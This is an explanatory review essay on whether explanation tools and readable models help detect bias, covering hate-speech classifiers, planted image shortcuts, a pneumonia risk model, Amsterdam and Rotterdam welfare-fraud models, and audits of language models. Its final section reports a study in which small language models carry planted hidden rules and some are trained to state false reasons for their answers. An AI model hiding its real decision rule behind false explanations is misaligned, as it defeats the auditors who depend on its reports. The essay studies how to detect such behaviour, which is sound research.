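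Proxies are also hard to rank when features overlap. In an example from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), SHAP ranks postcode as the third most important feature. When the developer retrains the model on the same data with a different random seed, postcode drops to eighth and income rises to third. The paper argues that for such pairs of features, an audit of a single model is about as reliable as a coin toss. An audit of three protected attributes, each with an unstable proxy like this, would get all three right one time in eight. The paper suggests training many models and combining their rankings. The combined ranking describes what the data tend to produce, but the bank uses only one model, and that model may depend on postcode more than the others do.

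Some proxies consist of several features that reveal the group only in combination, which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls complex proxies. SHAP divides the credit among these features, so each may look unimportant. Other tools don't look for proxies. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool that searches for changes to a protected attribute that would alter a decision, and acknowledges that the tool does not account for proxies.

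### Sixteen explanation methods and hate speech

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of these tools against a measure of bias. It covers five language models that classify online comments as toxic or not. The researchers trained two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task, and gave Llama 3.2 and two sizes of Qwen3 only instructions. The comments came from two public datasets and mentioned a race, gender or religion. The researchers left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic.

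They first measured the individual unfairness of each prediction by swapping the words that identify a group. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic, and the probability falls to 50% when the comment mentions Christians instead and 60% when it mentions Jews. The average after the swaps is 55%, so the unfairness is 15 percentage points. They then applied 16 variants of explanation methods to the original comment and recorded how much weight each assigned to the group word. A useful method should assign that word more weight when the unfairness is greater.

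The table shows the correlation between the two for some of the methods, on comments that mention race. The last column shows faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. The researchers measured it by hiding the words that each method ranked highest and recording how far the prediction fell.

| Method | How it scores a word | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Faithfulness, BERT |
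|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | Hides the word and measures the change in output | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | The same, but separates increases from decreases | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | Reads how strongly the model attends to the word | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Gradient (L2) | Measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's internal representation | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
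| DecompX | Follows the word's contribution through the network | 0.40 | not tested | 16.08 |
| KernelSHAP | Estimates Shapley values | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods are effective at detecting biased predictions. This fits the results for BERT but overstates those for Qwen3-4B, where even a correlation of 0.32 leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained. SHAP did poorly on both models, and the study did not include LIME.

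Faithfulness did not predict how well a method found bias. DecompX was the most faithful method on BERT but only moderately good at finding bias, while the best method for finding bias had one of the lowest faithfulness scores. The researchers suggest two reasons: faithfulness depends on the weights of all the words in a comment while bias detection depends only on the group words, and hiding a word is a different test from replacing it with the name of another group. A developer who picks an explanation tool for its faithfulness score may therefore pick the wrong one for finding bias.

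Even a weak correlation can help someone decide which predictions to check first. When the researchers flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the highest gradient scores, the flagged predictions had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the rest. Asking the model whether bias had influenced its answers was a much worse way to find unfair predictions. Its answer was yes for only 86 of 4,000 predictions, and those were less unfair on average than the others.

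This experiment's measure of bias needs no explanation tool, because anyone who can query the model can swap the group words and see whether the answer changes. Occlusion, the best method on BERT, also works by changing the inputs and needs only black-box access. So the results show that explanations can stand in for a test of outputs, but it is less clear that they reveal anything such a test would miss. One possible advantage of explanations is that they need a shorter list of words. For gender, the methods worked almost as well when the researchers looked only at the weights on a few pronouns as when they used all 222 words for each gender.

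Measuring unfairness directly was clearly better than using explanations for choosing among models. Wang and colleagues took several versions of each model, including some made less biased by developers' usual methods, and ranked them by the average weight that explanation methods gave to group words in a sample of 200 or 500 comments. They also ranked the versions by individual unfairness in the same sample. No explanation method consistently matched the unfairness ranking, which for the instructed models perfectly predicted the order on new comments. The researchers suspect that reducing a model's bias also changes how explanation methods assign weights, which makes comparisons between versions unreliable. Neither approach could predict which version would have the most equal error rates across groups.

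Explanations did better as a training signal. The researchers trained models to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises weight on group words, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. In one set of runs with BERT, this reduced the gap in missed toxic comments between those about Black and White people from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell by only one point. The same method couldn't improve everything, though. Even the version chosen for its equal treatment of harmless comments had a gap of 3.3 points in false alarms, up from 1.0.

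Adding copies of the training comments with the group words swapped, which uses no explanations, reduced BERT's individual unfairness on race from 3.17 to 0.50 points. The best-known alternative in the study, a penalty on one kind of gradient-based explanation, reduced it to about 1.5. Combining the two reduced it almost to zero. Penalising the weights could in principle have hidden the models' reliance on group words, but occlusion and most of the L2 methods could still detect the biased predictions afterwards. Attention-based explanations became much less useful.

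### Faults that nobody suspects

Wang and colleagues knew which words to look at, but much of the appeal of explanation tools is that they have exposed surprising faults, such as a model that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the tools help people find a fault they don't already suspect.

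The researchers planted faults in image models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. In one case, they added a hospital's text tag to all the training X-rays of children before puberty so that the model would learn to associate the tag with that age. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. They confirmed each fault by adding the same tag, stripes or blur to new images. They counted a model as faulty if this changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

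Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that matter most to the model, highlighted the tag when it was present, but they also tended to highlight it for models that didn't rely on it. When the image had no tag, the heatmaps of a faulty model gave little sign that anything was wrong. They were also poor at revealing the blur.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend using a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Among people who weren't warned that the model might be faulty, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Explanations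 that showed influential training examples lowered the rating of sound models just as much.

Among people the researchers had warned, only those with a tool called TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user specifies, such as "stripes", so someone has to think of the concept first. Once they have, the user could also add stripes to some images and see whether the model's answers change, which is how the researchers had confirmed the faults.

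Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each planted fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes, then trained a classifier to tell them apart from their explanations alone. On new models, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that a developer could find an unsuspected fault the same way, because the classifier had learned from dozens of models with the fault it was looking for, and the developer would have no such collection.

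More recent methods are meant to work even when no one suspects a particular shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, and found shortcuts based on small patches that conventional methods had missed. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes how to detect and name such shortcuts from a model's weights, without examples in which the shortcut fails. Both methods are promising, but a person still has to judge whether a feature is a shortcut or a legitimate clue. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) found that detecting complex shortcuts with standard explanation software remains difficult and usually requires domain knowledge.

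Explanation tools can reveal faults that ordinary accuracy tests miss. If every X-ray from one hospital carries a tag, the images set aside for testing will carry it too, and a model that relies on the tag will do well on them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points this out and notes that audits with explanation tools have repeatedly found unexpected faults in models with high accuracy. A heatmap concentrated on the tag can alert a developer to the problem, provided she looks at the right images.

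### What the tools promise

Many policy documents assume a close link between explanation and fairness. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that mention explainable AI also discuss fairness. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined claims about the link in 175 scientific articles and sorted the claims into seven types. These included claims about reporting on a model's fairness, finding the source of unfairness, reducing unfairness, and how people perceive fairness. They found that the claims were often vague or went beyond what the tools can do. They ask anyone who makes such a claim to specify the method, the kind of fairness and who benefits.

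That advice would help in assessing a study that Baker and Xiang cite as evidence, in which researchers trained models to predict whether young offenders would offend again. LIME showed that the models relied heavily on fixed characteristics such as sex and nationality when these were available, and Baker and Xiang call its explanations essential to revealing the bias. But the researchers also compared models trained with and without these characteristics, and found that those trained with them produced more false alarms for men and foreigners. That comparison of outputs would have revealed the disparity and pointed to its cause without LIME, which added a second, independent sign of the mechanism.

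Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, examined what four explanation approaches offer for investigating bias. They used COMPAS data, a set of records on American defendants, to test LIME, IBM's AI Explainability 360, the importance scores of a random forest, and the coefficients of a logistic regression. All four could identify influential features. None had a function for flagging problems in data preparation or for examining attributes that the user marks as sensitive. Only IBM's toolkit could compare accuracy between groups.

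This 2021 checklist of functions doesn't measure how well any of them works, and newer software may offer more. The logistic regression's coefficients did show that being under 25 and being African American raised a person's predicted risk the most, which should make any user suspicious. But the researchers worry that the same user could easily overlook proxies or a lack of data about some groups.

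### Do people judge fairness better with explanations?

Even a correct explanation helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. *Explaining Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared four styles of explanation in an experiment with more than 160 online workers. Some styles made a model seem less fair than others did. The best style for exposing a problem may depend on whether the fault affects the whole model or involves inconsistent treatment of two similar people. People's prior views about algorithms also affected their judgements.

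*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a model that was biased on gender, either directly or through a proxy. Explanations helped them notice direct bias but had no significant effect on whether they noticed proxy bias. Explanations also made their decisions less equal between the genders, even though more of them recognised that a directly biased model was unfair. The paper concludes that explanations led people to accept the model's biases. When the bias was through a proxy, explanations also made decisions more accurate, which may be one reason they seem helpful to users.

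Wang and colleagues ran a small study in which people looked at explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. With the best method, occlusion without direction, the ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43. With the method people found easiest to understand, the correlation was 0.12. Nobody rated the predictions without an explanation, so the study can compare the methods but can't show how much they helped. The results do suggest that clear-looking output isn't a good reason for a developer to choose a tool.

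### Why causal assumptions come back

Popoola and Sheppard address a kind of unfairness that approval rates may not show. For example, a bank might approve two applicants who differ only in their group, even though its model counts debt more heavily against one of them. Popoola and Sheppard call explanations fair if, among people with the same relevant features, the explanations have the same distribution in every group.

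They argue that observational data can't establish this without causal assumptions. Like counterfactual fairness, the definition compares how a person fared with how the same person would have fared in another group, which no record shows. An auditor can look for similar people in the other group, but they may differ in ways nobody recorded. If she instead changes the group on an application, she has to decide which other features to change with it, as in any matched-pair test.

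Popoola and Sheppard also state, more generally, that any method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs will give the same explanations for some pairs of models in which one is fair in this sense and the other is unfair. They conclude that no such method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Companies can also produce misleading explanations. A tool can still find a fault, but finding no fault is only weak evidence that the model is fair.

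The argument is close to the one Hardt and colleagues made about group statistics, and it has a similar gap. Popoola and Sheppard's definition excludes proxies from the relevant features, so somebody must decide which features are proxies before running the test. In the loan example, the SHAP values in the table pass if district is a legitimate measure of risk, because two people with the same income and district get the same values whatever their group. The same values fail if district is a proxy, because among people with high incomes, district adds 10.5 points for 90% of group A and subtracts 10.5 points for 90% of group B.

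## Do models built to be readable make bias easier to find and fix?

Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build models that people can read instead of using explanation tools on opaque ones. An explanation that agreed with the original model in every case would be a copy of it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some people. With an interpretable model, people can read the actual rule that makes the decisions, which Rudin expects to make bias easier to detect and debate. Readability did help in a well-known medical case, but Amsterdam chose a readable model to screen welfare applications and still couldn't get it to treat groups equally.

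Rudin's example of a misleading explanation is an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted their own formula to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that the formula may only reflect race's correlation with age and criminal history. The company that sells COMPAS keeps the model secret, so outsiders can't check by reading it.

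### A score made of curves

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Some versions also include terms for a few pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, such as 1 if a patient dies and 0 if not, and $E[y]$ is the predicted probability that $y = 1$. The function $g$ converts a probability $p$ into a score, usually the log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The constant $\beta_0$ is the starting score, each $f_j$ is the curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is a grid of values for a pair of features, which developers can display as a coloured map.

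*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a popular version called the explainable boosting machine. It builds each curve from many small decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions. Training cycles through the features many times, and at each feature it adds a small tree that corrects a little of the remaining error. Because the steps are small, the order of the features doesn't matter, and the model tends to divide a shared effect among correlated features.

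Readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared the two kinds on ten datasets, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model, averaged 0.866, the same as the best opaque model, but on one set of intensive-care records it scored 0.834 and a random forest scored 0.860. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which explainable boosting machines also performed about as well as opaque models. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and these results largely support her view for tables of meaningful features. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

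### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but another system learned rules that people could read. One of these rules was that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

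*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that relied on the model's prediction might have sent these patients home.

The project's researchers could have corrected this in the neural networks, for instance by removing the asthma feature. They decided against using the networks because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women if those women had also received extra care. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each feature a fixed weight. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

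Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It has 46 curves and 10 terms for pairs of features, and it was slightly more accurate than the random forest they compared it with. The score starts at about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. For an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5°C, age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1. If the other features make no difference, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk. If asthma subtracted 0.3 (an invented figure), the same patient with asthma would have a 24% risk. A doctor who looks at the asthma graph will see a value below zero where she expects one above it, and the developer can set it to zero. The other curves stay as they are, and because each curve averages zero over the training patients, removing one does not change the average score.

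Reading the graphs also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death too, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. An odd shape in the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently recorded everyone in that range as zero, meaning normal. This is good evidence that readable models can expose faults nobody suspects, which the heatmaps in the previous section did poorly. But having only 56 graphs to read helped. For a second model, which predicted hospital readmissions and had more than 4,000 terms, Caruana and colleagues examined only the most important terms for three patients.

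### Why an ordinary test would have missed it

Developers usually test a model on records they have set aside, but the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care too. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 15% would die if sent home. One model predicts a 5% risk of death for these patients and another predicts 15%. The table shows each model's average squared error.

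| | Predicts 5% | Predicts 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received intensive care | 0.0475 | 0.0575 |
| Patients sent home | 0.1375 | 0.1275 |

The hospital's records show who died after treatment, but the hospital needs to know who would die without it. The dangerous model would therefore score better than the safer one in a test on those records. A test on patients sent home would reverse that result, but doctors can't ethically send people home to find out. The problem is similar to the one with the cost label in the health-care model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

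A matched-pair test, another kind of output test, could have caught the fault. The predicted risk would usually be lower for a patient with asthma than for an otherwise identical patient without it, and a doctor would find that suspicious. Repeating the test for all 46 features would take little effort, even with a neural network, so a readable model wasn't strictly necessary.

The additive model would still have been the safer choice, because it uses only the combinations of features it displays. A neural network can combine features in any way, so a dangerous pattern might appear only in patients with a particular combination. 46 features form 1,035 pairs, and many more larger groups.

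### Editing a curve

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, make it rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, overall and for particular groups, and shows what the affected people have in common. It also records each edit so that the user can reverse it.

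A physician and several researchers used the program to edit a pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero, though they acknowledged that perhaps it should raise the risk. The model also gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, possibly because the data included so few patients over 100. The team raised these patients' predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000, this affected 28 people and produced two new false alarms, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. A developer who accepted only edits that improved the test score would have rejected this one, but the physicians were more worried about denying care to old people who needed it. The program also showed that the edit disproportionately affected women, who tend to live longer.

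Caruana and colleagues warn that deleting a feature and retraining the model changes the curves of correlated features. Without the asthma column, a new model might attribute some of the benefit of intensive care to wheezing or chronic lung disease. Editing the asthma curve in the trained model avoids this, but it doesn't remove any of the benefit already attributed to those features.

People who can read a curve may still disagree about what to do with it. Wang, Kale and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model that predicts whether people will repay loans. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a slightly lower score than those with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, since such applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one because they thought a model should not "punish people with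 no debt". Another participant was uncomfortable with the change and would have consulted finance experts first.

### What a readable rule leaves out

A curve shows what a model has learned, but not why the data contain that pattern. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's insurance or activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be an accident of the data. Chang and colleagues found that the predicted risk of death dips near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Doctors begin more aggressive treatment at these thresholds, which probably explains the dips, but someone who didn't know this could read the curve correctly without understanding why it dips.

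Equally accurate readable models can also differ in whether they show a bias. On the COMPAS data, Chang and colleagues trained one additive model that scored 0.745 and showed almost no effect of race, and another that scored 0.743 and showed a strong one. The first model's training procedure favours using few features, so the model may have relied on features correlated with race instead of race itself. A developer who saw only that model might conclude that race made no difference. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend models that spread their weight over more features for finding bias, even though people often prefer models with fewer features because they are easier to explain.

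Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a very short rule that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a Florida county, it was as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A short rule is also easier to apply correctly. If each entry on a form has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

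Anyone can see that this rule does not use race. But the rule would look the same whether a long criminal record reflected more crime or heavier policing. To find out which, we would need information about the police. Because the rule is readable, a defendant can still see exactly which condition counted against him and dispute it.

Rudin proposes a law that would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which whoever deploys the opaque model must prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Rudin also suggests a weaker law that would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. These proposals seem reasonable for tabular data, where interpretable models often lose little accuracy, but a model that satisfied them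 could still be unfair.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, yet more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find wrongdoing in a larger share of investigations.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine and trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 features, including applicants' assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

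In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reviewed the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness as the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives this and other measures for the original model. The investigation was based on the model and on results that the city calculated for the reporters.

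| | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the model was also more often right when it flagged them. The figures imply that labellers marked about 60% of these applicants as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch nationals. This could reflect a real difference in the applications. It could also reflect the labellers' judgement, since the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

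The city tried to remove the disparity by reweighting the training data, which means changing how much each past case counts. Among people whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the others, and it did the opposite among people whose cases had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

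| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch nationals | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch nationals (30% more likely); people with non-Western nationalities (almost twice as likely) | Men (14% more likely) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationalities | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals | Women (22% more likely) |

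Before the pilot, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*. However, the reweighting had widened a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the register. The nationality and sex disparities reversed. The model also led to more investigations than before, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city had spent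 roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to using caseworkers, whose own decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

Readability had some benefits. The city could show which data had led to a flag, and reporters could create an imaginary applicant and see how the model would score them. A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop age and reduce the number of features, but the council needed only a list of the features to do this, not a readable model.

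But the city found the bias by counting wrongly flagged people in each group, which it could have done with any model. Nationality was not a feature, so there was no nationality curve to inspect. The disparity had to come through the 15 permitted features, and an additive model makes it easy to see which ones. If the number of addresses added an average of 0.3 to the scores of non-Dutch applicants and subtracted 0.1 from those of Dutch applicants, it would add 0.4 to the gap between their average scores. The city would still have needed to find out whether people with many addresses made more mistakes or whether past investigators had been more suspicious of them. It reduced the disparity by reweighting, without answering that question.

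The training data were also very different from the applications the model was used on. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was therefore too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to correct. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, since the pilot was fairly small, or patterns from past investigations may not have held for new applicants. A developer could not have discovered the reversal by reading the curves, because they described only the training data.

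### What reporters found in Rotterdam

Rotterdam's model was much harder to read, but reporters learned more about the possible origins of its bias. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud risk and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. The model used 315 inputs and combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and, after long negotiations, the model file. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the source code of a web page that displayed charts.

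The reporters tested the model by copying the data and changing only one characteristic for everyone. People were 2.22 times as likely to get a high-risk score with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Parents were over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the disparity therefore came from characteristics that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The reporters ran these tests on the model file without having to understand its 500 trees, so anyone who could submit records and see the scores could have done the same.

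The other material revealed things that no number of queries could have shown. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores, so those scores were based on very little evidence. The city had also chosen some past cases through anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. These methods can make a group look more prone to fraud because of how the city chose whom to investigate.

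The documents showed that the model used caseworkers' subjective comments, including remarks on people's appearance, as well as about 20 variables related to language. The code contained a script for checking whether certain groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

The reporters did not have the fraud labels, so they could not compare error rates as they did in Amsterdam, or tell whether the high scores for young people were wrong. Rotterdam's officials did have the labels, as well as the code and the data. They changed the selection of variables four times but could not eliminate the bias, and they suspended the model in 2021.

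## Does access to the inside of a language model help to find its bias?

Access to a language model's internals can help to find its bias, but in most comparisons so far it has helped less than questioning the model well. In the most tightly controlled comparison, the only white-box tools that reliably helped were those that measure which inputs a decision depends on, and an auditor can also learn that by changing the inputs.

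A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in each of its dozens of layers before it chooses the next token. An auditor with white-box access can record or change these numbers, but needs tools to interpret them, unlike a doctor reading the curves of an additive model.

It is hard to tell whether a tool for examining a model's internals works on an ordinary model, because nobody has a full list of the model's biases to check the auditor's diagnosis against. Researchers therefore train models to follow biased rules they have chosen, give auditors different tools, and see which auditors identify the rules. The comparison is fair because the researchers know the right diagnosis and all the auditors examine the same models.

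### Four ways to look inside

Gradient attribution, another method in the hate-speech study, measures how much a tiny change in the numbers that represent each input word would change the output.

The logit lens converts the activations from a middle layer into words, using the step that the model normally applies only after its last layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would have written if it had stopped at that layer.

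A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. People or language models label each feature based on the passages that activate it most. The labels can be misleading. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes.

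Steering changes a model's activations instead of only reading them. Researchers record activations for two contrasting sets of texts, such as honest and dishonest statements, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. They add the result, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs and see how its answers change.

### Hidden rules for buying a car

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted rules in 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Some copies decided whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it, such as its brand, condition and price. Others decided whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violated a policy. Each rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of the ten facts. One of the simplest rules was to buy the car if it was used. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples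 and kept it only if it followed its rule in more than 95% of new cases.

They also trained a third of the models to answer only yes or no, a third to add the true reason, and a third to add a false reason that cited only facts the rule did not use.

The auditor was another language model, GPT-5.1. The researchers gave it ten randomly chosen cases with the planted model's answers and had it infer the rule. In some tests they also gave it the planted model's own explanations, which they obtained by starting the reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model finish. In others they gave it the output of one white-box tool. GPT-4.1 then applied the inferred rule to 90 further cases, and the researchers counted how often its decisions matched the planted model's.

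They controlled the explanations because a white-box tool can look impressive when a simple question would have revealed the same thing. Suppose the auditor has the ten questions and answers $D$ and an explanation $V$, and wants to predict the decision $Y$ in a new case $X$. Zhong and colleagues proved that adding a tool's output $W$ can raise the best achievable accuracy by no more than

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

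where $I$ is the information that $W$ provides about $Y$ beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already provide. If the tool only repeats what the explanation gave away, $I$ is zero and so is the gain. Otherwise the limit is generous. A gain of 5 percentage points requires only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 units of information, which is less than a hundredth of what we learn from the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

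The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over rules of all sizes. RelP is a form of gradient attribution that changes how the calculation passes back through the layers. Circuit tracing tries to map the chain of features that leads from the input to the answer.

| What the auditor had besides the ten answers | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
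| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| A search through decision trees, with no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the explanations were true, reading them worked better than any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, the two gradient methods raised the auditor's score by roughly 3 to 5 points over using the answers alone, and the other tools added almost nothing. The auditor never received explanations and a tool's output together, so we don't know whether a tool would have added anything to a true explanation.

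The last row comes from a program that generated 200,000 decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers, and had them vote on each new case. It did about as well as simple gradients without access to the inside of the model. It had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, and the rule was one. Even so, some of the benefit of white-box tools may be available to anyone who makes better use of the same answers.

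Gradients were more useful for finding out which facts mattered. For models without explanations, an average of 90% of the facts the auditor named using RelP were in the rule, compared with 69% when the auditor had only the answers. An auditor looking for bias would care more about this than about overall accuracy, because learning that a lender's model uses race is more important than recovering its exact income cut-off.

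The design also made the task hard for auditors without white-box access, because they could not choose their questions. In practice, an auditor could change a car's condition from used to new, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers. Zhong and colleagues used a test of this kind to confirm which facts each model relied on. They varied one fact 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted it as relevant if the answer changed more than 1% of the time. RelP's advantage was largest, at about 10 points, when the auditor saw only three answers, and it shrank as the number of answers grew. White-box tools therefore seem most valuable when an auditor can ask only a few questions.

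### Representing a task and computing a decision

Zhong and colleagues convincingly explain why most of the tools failed. They distinguish between task representation, in which the activations encode the facts of the case, and decision computation, in which some of those facts change the answer.

One model's rule was to buy any used car. One of its ten cases was a white 2016 BMW with cloth seats, in used condition, for $37,259. RelP gave its highest score to condition, at 7.85, and its lowest to colour, at 0.91. Price came second at 6.82 although the rule ignored it, so this case alone would not have been conclusive. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the BMW brand, car safety and the condition of goods. These describe the car correctly, but they would probably be active for any used BMW, whatever rule the model followed.

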